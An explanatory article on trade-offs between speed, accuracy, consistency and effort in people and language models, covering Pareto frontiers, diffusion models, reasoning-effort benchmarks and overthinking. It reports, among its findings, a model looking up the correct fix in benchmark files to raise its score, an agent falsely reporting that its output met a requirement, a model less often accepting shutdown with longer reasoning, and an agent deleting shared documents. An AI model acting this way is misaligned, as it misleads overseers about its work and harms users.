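# Trade-offs between speed, reliability, exploration and caution in general intelligence

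## What a trade-off is, and why a correlation can hide one

Two good properties trade off when, with fixed resources, having more of one means having less of the other. People who hurry through a page of sums make more mistakes. An animal that spends the morning looking for new feeding grounds eats less that morning. Psychologists, biologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied such cases, mostly separately. Whether such properties must conflict now matters in artificial intelligence too, because developers want one system that handles many kinds of task and is also quick, dependable, inventive, adaptable and careful.

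A trade-off between two properties is defined for a fixed amount of time, money or computing power. Every system, or every setting of one system, that those resources allow is an option with a score on each property. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well on both properties and better on one of them. The options that no other option dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. There is a trade-off when the frontier has more than one point, because moving from one point to another improves one property and worsens the other. If a single option is best on both properties, the frontier is one point and there is no trade-off.

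### Language models in brief

Much of the evidence about artificial systems comes from large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The model gives each possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which is called *sampling*. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). A high temperature evens out the probabilities. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and at zero the program always takes that token. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reasoning, used temperature zero to make its runs reproducible. At ordinary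 temperatures, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *reasoning budget* is how much text or computation a model may spend on a problem before it answers, and vendors usually offer it as a setting with levels such as low, medium and high. (The label is not itself a quantity of computation. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high.)

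After the model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt by comparing the final number against the correct answer or by running the code. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over many steps rather than giving one answer. Software around the model, the *harness*, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An early mistake can affect every later step.

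### Along the frontier, beyond it and inside it

People use "trade-off" for changes that have little in common. Someone who raises a model's reasoning budget and gets better answers for more money is *moving along* a frontier. The gains usually shrink as spending rises. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle tests for AI, plots score against cost and connects each model's effort levels with a line. These lines typically flatten.

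*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a test on words such as "here" and "that", whose meaning depends on the situation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a balanced accuracy of 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning effort, which cost 5.56 cents a trial. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.965 at *low* effort for 0.30 cents a trial. GPT-5.2's best setting is therefore on the frontier for GPT-5.2 but well inside the frontier for the models on the market. A frontier depends on which options are included, and a measured frontier includes only the options that somebody tried.

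*Moving the frontier* means making combinations possible that no setting could reach before. In December 2024, a high-compute configuration of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. About a year later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at a cost that OpenAI put at roughly 390 times lower than the o3 preview's. Score and cost both improved, but there is still a trade-off between them, and it may be just as steep on the new frontier. The frontier can also move in small steps. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, credited GPT-5.6 Sol with a new frontier of score against tokens. The model used about 15,000 tokens a task, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5.

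A wasteful system sits inside its frontier, so it can improve on both properties at once without any new invention. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's tests of the model at six effort levels on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. With a standard harness, maximum effort scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while medium effort scored 38.6% and cost $48,090. Every lower setting scored worse and cost more than the maximum, so there was no trade-off among these six. With a second harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, two settings were on the frontier: maximum effort, at 98.6% for $17,332, and high effort, at 99.9% for $18,817. The 1.3-point gap between them is small enough that it could be noise.

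OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same kind of slack in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored about three times as high, with fewer output tokens, once the company retained its reasoning and let it condense its history. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point in the same direction. *Think Just Enough* (2025) found slack in the reasoning itself. Its method used entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs) as a sign of confidence, and saved at least 30% of tokens with accuracy roughly unchanged.

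A system that scores well on one property and badly on another might just be badly set up, so the bad score is no evidence that the good one required it. Improving both scores isn't evidence that there was no trade-off, either.

### Four properties of any working system

Speed, exploration, stability and caution come from different research traditions, and Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, a psychologist and a biologist, tried to put them on one map. They describe any system with a function, natural or artificial, by four properties:

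- *Performance* is the ability to produce the intended result.
- *Efficiency* is the ability to do so with little use of resources, including time, energy and memory.
- *Robustness* is the ability to keep performing under perturbations such as noise, damage or failed components.
- *Flexibility* is the ability to keep performing over a broad range of inputs, including new ones.

In this scheme, speed is efficiency in the use of time, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy is one between efficiency and performance. In many models of decision-making, it arises because the decision-maker samples a noisy signal, and each further sample improves the estimate but takes time. The trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option known so far) is also one between efficiency and performance, since the main drawback of exploring is the time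 it takes. Exploring can also allow more flexibility later.

In the literature that Del Giudice and Crespi draw on, *stability* is another name for robustness. It conflicts with flexibility because a system that screens out odd inputs to suppress noise will also screen out some genuine new information. They give the example of software that recognises aircraft from pictures. The software can't discover a new model if its list of models is fixed, but if it can extend the list, it has to distinguish a secret aircraft from a familiar one seen from an unusual angle.

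Caution appears on the map as *pessimistic strategies*, which prepare for the worst case. They are more robust to rare disasters, but they perform worse in normal conditions and pass up good opportunities.

Reliability fits these categories less neatly. For AI agents, it means that a system behaves consistently across runs, withstands disturbances, can predict its own failures, and does limited harm when it fails. Robustness covers some of this. Consistency across runs is closer to what statisticians call low variance, which Del Giudice and Crespi accept can be classed under either robustness or performance. They offer the categories as a heuristic, so the categories can suggest where to look for a conflict but can't establish that a given system has one.

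The part of their paper that bears most on AI concerns a third property. Averaging many statistical models, each of which fits its data too closely, cancels much of the error and gives predictions that are both accurate and steady. The price is computation. Simple rules of thumb can beat elaborate methods on noisy data, even when the elaborate methods have unlimited time, which looks like something for nothing until one notices that each rule works only in the kind of environment it suits. The price there is flexibility. A chart with two axes can therefore show a gain on both while the loss sits on an axis nobody drew. (Sometimes there is no hidden price. Del Giudice and Crespi also note that engineers can rearrange the parts of a poor design into a more robust one, which is a case of starting inside the frontier.)

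### How a real trade-off becomes a positive correlation

Del Giudice and Crespi warn against looking for a trade-off by plotting one property against the other and checking for a downward slope, as an observer might do who can compare many systems but cannot adjust any of them. If some people process information much faster than others, they may answer both sooner and more accurately. Speed and accuracy will then rise together across the group, even though every person in it loses accuracy by hurrying.

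This example uses invented numbers. Nine systems each have a budget of points to divide between speed and accuracy, so each point added to one is taken from the other. Each cell lists speed first, then accuracy.

| Budget | Leans to speed | Even split | Leans to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| 20 | 11, 9 | 10, 10 | 9, 11 |
| 30 | 16, 14 | 15, 15 | 14, 16 |

Within each row the correlation is −1, a perfect trade-off, but across all nine systems it is about +0.92. If the budgets are changed to 18, 20 and 22, and the leaning systems put 8 points more into one property than into the other, the correlation across the nine becomes about −0.88, even though the rule for spending is the same.

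Two quantities x and y are positively correlated across systems when the systems differ more in their total budget, x + y, than in how they divide it, which is their lean, x − y. This follows from the identity Cov(x, y) = ¼[Var(x + y) − Var(x − y)], which holds for any two quantities.

Biologists call this the Y-model, which van Noordwijk and de Jong published in 1986. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* applies it to animals that must defend themselves against two enemies at once. Fig trees are a real example of a hidden trade-off, because their seeds and pollinating wasps compete for the same fruit. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* reports that researchers saw the expected trade-off only after they controlled for differences in the figs' resources.

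A negative correlation can also appear without a trade-off. Knops and Koenig (2012), in *Sex Allocation in California Oaks*, found a negative correlation between male and female reproduction in three oak species, but rejected the explanation that the two competed for resources. Female reproduction rose with a tree's overall growth, which varied with water and soil, and the oaks put more into female than male function. Those two facts were enough to produce the correlation.

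A correlation between two properties, whether positive or negative, therefore doesn't show whether they trade off. *Allocation tradeoffs and life histories* defines trade-offs as causal relations, so the right test is to hold resources fixed, increase one property and measure the other. Psychologists do this when they pay volunteers to answer faster and find that accuracy falls.

Changing one setting on one language model is a cleaner way to study a trade-off than comparing different models on a public leaderboard. Models with more computing power and better training tend to score higher on many tests at once, and, as argued above, such positive correlations reveal little about what any one model gives up. It is also hard to equalise the resources that different models use. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) cautions that ranking models at their strongest settings can confuse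 effort with capability, since GPT-5.5 offers an effort level above "high" and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not.

### One model that always solves half, and one that sometimes solves all

There are several ways to measure how often a system succeeds. *Accuracy*, also called pass@1, is the share of tasks done correctly, averaged over tasks and attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a shop that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to get them right every time.

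If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Both are then averaged over tasks. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

In an invented example, model A always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem 30% of the time.

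| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 30% |
| pass@2 | 50% | 51% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.007% |

Model A has higher average accuracy and is much more consistent. Model B is slightly more likely to succeed at least once in two attempts, and far more likely to in ten. Which is better depends on whether anyone can check the answers. A mathematician with a proof-checker can run B ten times and keep whatever passes. An airline can't rebook a passenger eight times and keep the best attempt, so it would do better with A.

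An average success rate hides all this. Someone who knew only that A succeeds half the time might compute its pass^8 as 0.5^8, or 0.4%, when the true figure is 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states the general rule that hidden differences between tasks make it more likely that all attempts succeed, and less likely that at least one does, than the average suggests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance variation between runs.

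Is there a trade-off here in the strict sense? Not on a single task, where a higher p raises both measures. Across tasks there is one, and for two attempts it is exact. Since 1 − (1 − p)² equals 2p − p², averaging over tasks gives

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1.

At a fixed average accuracy, coverage and consistency over two attempts have a fixed sum, so raising one by a point lowers the other by a point. (The sum is 50 + 50 for A and 51 + 9 for B.) With more attempts the exchange is no longer one for one, but concentrating the same total success on fewer tasks still raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. Higher average accuracy allows both to rise, and a model that solved every task every time would face no trade-off.

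Real models fall between A and B. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a version of the open model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, on about 500 office tasks in five business settings. The average pass rate rose in all five settings, with the largest rise in banking support, from 0.479 to 0.624. With five attempts per task, the overall difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost disappeared. Milletarì and Kundu consider this consistent with the view that training mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Even in banking support, the observed pass rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks and fell on 28.

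## Speed against accuracy, and when longer reasoning makes answers worse

The mathematics of the trade-off between speed and accuracy goes back to wartime industry, where inspectors needed to know how many items to test before accepting or rejecting a batch.

### When to stop collecting evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on that question during the Second World War and published his answer, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in 1945. An analyst using the test decides after each observation whether to take another, whereas standard methods fixed the number of observations in advance.

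Suppose a tester must choose between two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester divides its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. If the product reaches an upper threshold, the tester accepts the first hypothesis. If it falls to a lower threshold, the tester accepts the second. Otherwise, the tester makes another observation. To hold the error rate near ε in both directions, the upper threshold should be about (1 − ε)/ε and the lower one its inverse. An error rate of 5% therefore requires odds of about 19 to 1 for either hypothesis.

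In an invented example, a tester must decide whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads-bias by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the tester can toss until heads or tails leads by a set number. Stopping at a lead of 4 gives the wrong answer 16.5% of the time and takes an average of 13.4 tosses. Waiting for a lead of 8 cuts the errors to 3.8% but takes an average of 37 tosses.

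Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who fixed the number of tosses in advance and went with the majority would need about 75 tosses to match that 3.8%, twice the sequential test's average. The sequential test saves tosses when the evidence is clear. For example, it stops if the first eight tosses are all heads, while someone using the fixed number has to keep tossing.

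The proof assumes there are only two hypotheses and that the observations are independent draws from one known distribution. When these assumptions hold, Wald's test is on the Pareto frontier, and only more informative observations can move the frontier.

### The drift-diffusion model

When observations arrive quickly and each one carries little information, the running total of evidence (the logarithm of Wald's product) behaves like a line that wanders at random while drifting towards the right answer. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff used this process, the *drift-diffusion model*, to explain how people retrieve memories. Psychologists have since fitted it to many quick two-way choices, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right.

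The total starts at zero, and the decision comes when it reaches +z (the right answer) or −z (the wrong one). The threshold z is the amount of evidence the decider demands. The drift A is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer comes in. With the noise set to 1,

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows.

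| Drift A | Threshold z | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

Doubling the threshold cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8%, but decisions take two and a half times as long. Doubling the drift instead cuts errors by the same amount and makes decisions faster than before. The threshold therefore sets the decider's position on the speed-accuracy frontier, which itself shifts when the drift changes. In experiments on people, instructions to hurry mainly lower the fitted threshold, and harder stimuli lower the fitted drift.

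When errors are rare, the formulas give an error rate of roughly exp(−2A²t), where t is the mean decision time. Each further halving of the error rate therefore adds the same amount of time, about 0.35/A².

The model also explains why slow answers can be worse on average even though taking more time improves accuracy. Suppose that half the questions are easy (A = 2), half are hard (A = 0.5), and the threshold is 1 for both. The easy ones take 0.48 time units with 1.8% errors, and the hard ones take 0.92 with 26.9% errors, so the slow answers are much less accurate overall. Yet taking longer on every question, by raising the threshold to 2, would reduce errors to 0.03% on the easy ones and 11.9% on the hard ones. Differences in difficulty hide the benefit of time here, much as differences in total budget hid the trade-off in the earlier table of nine systems.

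### What it costs to halve the errors

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared language models' runtimes with their accuracy on three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options), the hardest level of the mathematics set MATH, and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each test it fitted a curve through the models on the Pareto frontier. The runtimes are averages per question, most likely in seconds, but their ratios are the same in any unit.

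Halving the error rate was associated with 6.0 times the runtime on GPQA, 2.8 times on the mock AIME and 1.7 times on MATH. These estimates come from only 8 to 12 frontier models per test, and the 90% interval for GPQA is 5.3 to 11.3. When Epoch removed the OpenAI and Google models, which make up most of the frontier, the factors rose to 8.9, 3.0 and 2.5.

Each halving of the error rate therefore multiplies the runtime, whereas in a diffusion process with a fixed drift it only adds a constant amount of time. One likely reason is that a test mixes easy and hard questions. Once a system has answered the easy ones correctly, its remaining errors are on questions where evidence accumulates slowly. The curve also joins models from different companies, so it doesn't describe any one of them.

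For a single model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch has figures at several reasoning budgets. Each cell gives accuracy, then runtime.

| Reasoning budget | GPQA Diamond | MATH, level 5 | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 13 | 68%, 16 | 22%, 38 |
| 16K tokens | 77%, 113 | 86%, 110 | 47%, 186 |
| 32K tokens | 77%, 153 | 90%, 140 | 53%, 277 |
| 64K tokens | 77%, 164 | 91%, 153 | 58%, 313 |

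On GPQA, the smallest budget raised accuracy by 11 points but took almost nine times as long, and larger budgets gave no further improvement. On the mock AIME, accuracy was still rising at the largest budget. The budget is an upper limit, so quadrupling it from 16K to 64K lengthened the GPQA runs by only 45%.

The frontier moved a long way in less than two years. On GPQA, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% with a runtime of 8.6, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025, was faster and twice as accurate, scoring 64% with a runtime of 6.1. In diffusion terms, that looks like a higher drift. The comparison is imperfect because runtime also depends on the provider's hardware and how many customers share it. Epoch ran all the tests in 2025 but on different dates, and providers change their serving speeds. Twelve of the 19 models on at least one of the frontiers had "flash", "mini"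 or "nano" in their names, which usually marks a smaller model optimised for speed and cost, for instance by distillation (training it on a larger model's output).

### Effort settings in 2026

Epoch's data stop in mid-2025. For newer models, the fullest set of curves comes from *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which varied the effort setting of eight models while keeping tasks, prompts and harness fixed. Each model attempted 30 AIME 2026 problems ten times each and 198 GPQA questions four times each. The models also worked as agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with one attempt per task at each setting. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the models.

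| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPQA | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
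| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |

Most of the gain for the GPT-5.6 models comes from turning reasoning on. After that, the stronger model improves little, while the weaker Luna keeps improving up to the top setting. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports the same pattern on a test of word meanings, where extra effort added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 and more than seven for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), raising effort from high to extra-high gained GPT-5.5 just 0.3 points on GPQA and 1.3 on a harder exam. Some models still gain more from extra reasoning. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Exstill*, cite DeepSeek's figures for V4.1 Flash, which rose from 67.1% to 76.3% over eight tests while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

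Accuracy can also stay nearly flat far below 100% as reasoning increases. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a visual test on which GPT-5.5 went from 2.4% without reasoning to 10.6% at its highest effort, for nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Claude Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost. People did far better than either model. The models weren't picking up the right evidence from the image. A drift close to zero has the same effect in the diffusion model, where a higher threshold slows the decision but leaves accuracy close to chance.

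For agents, effort changes the number of steps as well as the length of each one. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that going from low to extra-high effort raised the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. When they also priced the user's waiting time at the average American wage, the total came to $4.62. Turning reasoning off, supposedly the cheapest setting, can also raise costs. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

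Scores that rise with reasoning effort may not reflect better reasoning, either. The software tasks in this study came from SWE-Bench Pro, whose files contain each project's history, including the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but much of the apparent benefit of effort on this test seems to have come from looking up the answer.

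### What overthinking means

*Overthinking* can mean that a model keeps reasoning after it has the right answer, which wastes time, or that the extra reasoning replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Only the first fits the usual account of speed and accuracy, in which extra time may not improve accuracy but does not reduce it.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured the two faults separately. They took a finished chain of reasoning, cut it off at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. This gives an accuracy P(k) and a length L(k) in tokens for each stopping point k. If k\* is the earliest point at which accuracy peaks and n is the end of the chain, then

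overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k\*)/L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k\*) − P(n)

Across six open models and four groups of tests, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below the peak. Most of the steps after the peak changed nothing. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not necessarily mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points, while on GPQA 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

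The estimate of harm is probably too high, because it uses the best of many noisy measurements as its reference. Suppose a chain's true accuracy was 70% at each of 32 stopping points. With 16 answers at each point, the highest measured accuracy would average about 91%, so the chain would seem to lose about 21 points by the end even though its true accuracy never changed. Many real chains are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which makes their measurements less noisy. Even so, a stopping rule applied without knowing the best point in advance might not recover all nine points.

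### Tasks on which longer reasoning fails

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse comes from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. "Inverse scaling" means that performance falls as some resource grows, in this case the amount of reasoning. They looked for tasks where this happens and built several.

One was a counting task with distractors. A prompt starts, for example, with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant statements full of numbers and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The task had 2,500 such questions and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code as the distractors.

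Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they requested a reasoning budget, either by prompting with a token count and a cue ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or by using OpenAI's built-in effort levels. In the *natural* setup, they asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget, sampled five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

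With the numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all. Its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both setups as its reasoning grew longer. With the code snippets, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30%, but only in the natural setup with five numerical distractors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, though o3 tended to write less on these questions.

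R1's collapse is more dramatic than Claude Opus 4's decline, but it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because nobody set the length of R1's responses. Comparing responses to the same question rules out differences in question difficulty, but a response may still be long because it went wrong early. Claude Opus 4's decline appeared when the experimenters changed the budget.

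In the reasoning traces behind the wrong answers, models picked up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. Familiar wording could also mislead them. When a trivial question resembled the birthday paradox (the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday), models tried to apply its complicated solution. On such questions, adding distractors *improved* accuracy in the controlled setup, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

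In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer without examples, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Other models gave mixed results. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed the problem.

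On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer answers were less accurate across models in the natural setup. The pattern was less consistent in the controlled setup, where Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell, and then recovered as answers got longer.

Accuracy doesn't always decline with longer reasoning. It stayed high on four standard sets of arithmetic problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC). GSM-IC consists of school problems with irrelevant sentences added, so distraction alone is not enough to produce the decline. Gema and colleagues chose their tasks to find failures, and most of the tasks are artificial, so their results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

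When asked whether it minded being switched off, a question with no correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot. No other model showed a consistent decline on this question, and results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for cases where a model reached a right answer and then abandoned it. They used two open models with 32 billion parameters each, a version of DeepSeek R1 and one called s1, and controlled how long each model reasoned. If a model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and if it reached the limit, they cut it off and made it answer. They repeated this at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

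On 60 AIME problems, the R1 model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at the smallest budget to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA, it peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens, then fell to 53.1%. On a set of problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for easy problems and at up to 8,000 for hard ones.

The evidence for the rise in these curves is much stronger than the evidence for the fall. Each of the 60 AIME problems is worth 1.7 points, so a loss of 0.9 points is less than one problem. The counts of changed answers are also hard to accept, because they conflict with the accuracy results. Zhou and colleagues report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But accuracy kept rising until 12,000 tokens, which requires the opposite.

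Their examination of 80 answers that had turned from right to wrong is more informative. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text had degenerated into repetition. In one typical chain, the model reached the correct count of 220, wrote that it might have counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198.

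*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found similar behaviour. Models lengthened their reasoning mainly by revising their own work, and shorter answers were more accurate on average. That average can mislead in the way the diffusion model predicts. When Zhou and colleagues did not control the length of the R1 model's answers, 71.9% of those under 4,000 tokens were right, compared with 44.7% of those over 12,000, but the long answers also tended to be on harder problems.

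### Whether newer models still overthink

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the distractor tasks on the models of 2026, so the only evidence on whether longer reasoning makes their answers worse is indirect and comes from the effort curves. On AIME and GPQA, none of the eight models tested by Sun and colleagues shows a clear decline at the highest effort settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 97.3% to 95.3% on AIME, which is well within the margin of error.

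On agent tasks, every model failed at its highest effort on some task that it had solved at its lowest. Either overthinking or chance could cause these reversals. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task at both settings would solve it at low effort and fail it at high effort 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on another test with four runs per task and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. Chance alone may also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort but 73 at extra-high.

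Some declines look more substantial. *CaveBench* (2026) tests how well models draw conclusions about physical apparatus from images. On the same 200 questions, more reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of a Gemini model from 15.5% to 8.0%. The paper suggests that longer reasoning may bring in more details of the image without ensuring that the model reads them correctly. Misreadings would then affect later steps, which would be a visual version of the distractor problem.

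*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, also found differences between makers. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Between medium and high effort, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 26.9 points to 26.2, and Qwen 3.8 Max from 26.3 to 24.4. Qwen's score may have fallen because longer reasoning filled its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. All 65 runs that ran out of space were Qwen's.

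Questions without a determinate answer seem to be a separate problem for longer reasoning. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that models recognised such questions 77.1% of the time when they answered directly. The rate fell progressively to 62.1% as they were told to reason at greater length. The same instructions made almost no difference on control questions that had an answer.

In the newer evidence, extra effort usually helps a strong model a little and seldom hurts it on standard tests. It does harm when the information given to the model is misleading, hard to read or insufficient. Developers may have trained away the old distractor failure, or the standard tests may still not cover it, as they didn't in 2025.

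### Why the diffusion model doesn't predict the decline

In the diffusion model, a higher threshold always reduces errors if the drift is positive. The model can produce inverse scaling only if the drift is negative, meaning the evidence on average favours the wrong answer. With a drift of A = −0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the error rate from 73% to 88%. But a negative drift puts the error rate above 50% at every threshold, so it can't describe Claude Opus 4, which started out almost always right.

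The diffusion process ends when the total reaches a threshold, and later noise cannot undo the decision. Neither assumption holds for a language model, which can reach the right answer, keep reasoning and reverse it, particularly if someone adds "Wait" whenever it would otherwise stop.

Suppose that in each further round of reasoning, a right answer turns wrong with probability a, and a wrong answer turns right with probability b. Accuracy then approaches b/(a + b), wherever it began. With invented values of a = 2% and b = 8%, the limit is 80%. After ten rounds, accuracy rises from 30% to 63% on hard questions and falls from 98% to 86% on easy ones. This would explain why accuracy declines on trivial counting but improves on competition mathematics, although nobody has fitted these numbers to a real model.

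The other assumption is that each moment brings new, independent evidence. A model reasoning about a fixed prompt receives no new observations. It works out more of what the prompt implies, and each step builds on text it has already written, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes two explanations for the resulting loss of accuracy. The first, from Wu and colleagues, is that every step carries some risk of error, so accuracy rises with length and then falls, and the best length gets shorter as models get more capable. The second, the paper's own, is that the model has a limited capacity to attend to its earlier text. Under either explanation, longer reasoning can lower accuracy on the same question.

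Another way to use extra time is to generate many separate answers and take a vote. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating this and lengthening a single chain as the same kind of budget, because they fail in different ways. Separate answers come closer to Wald's independent observations, since an error in one does not carry over to the next, but they still share the model's biases. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more votes make the wrong verdict more certain, as negative drift does. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to choose between them.

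An agent that runs its own code receives observations from outside its text, and these can stop it from abandoning a correct result as it reasons further. But the agent's check has to measure what the task requires. In one Terminal-Bench task that Sun and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the test's checker found that it did not. The low-effort run passed the test.

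## Reliability against peak capability

Anyone who depends on an agent needs to know its accuracy, but also whether the same request will work again tomorrow, whether different wording will break it, and how much damage a failure can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

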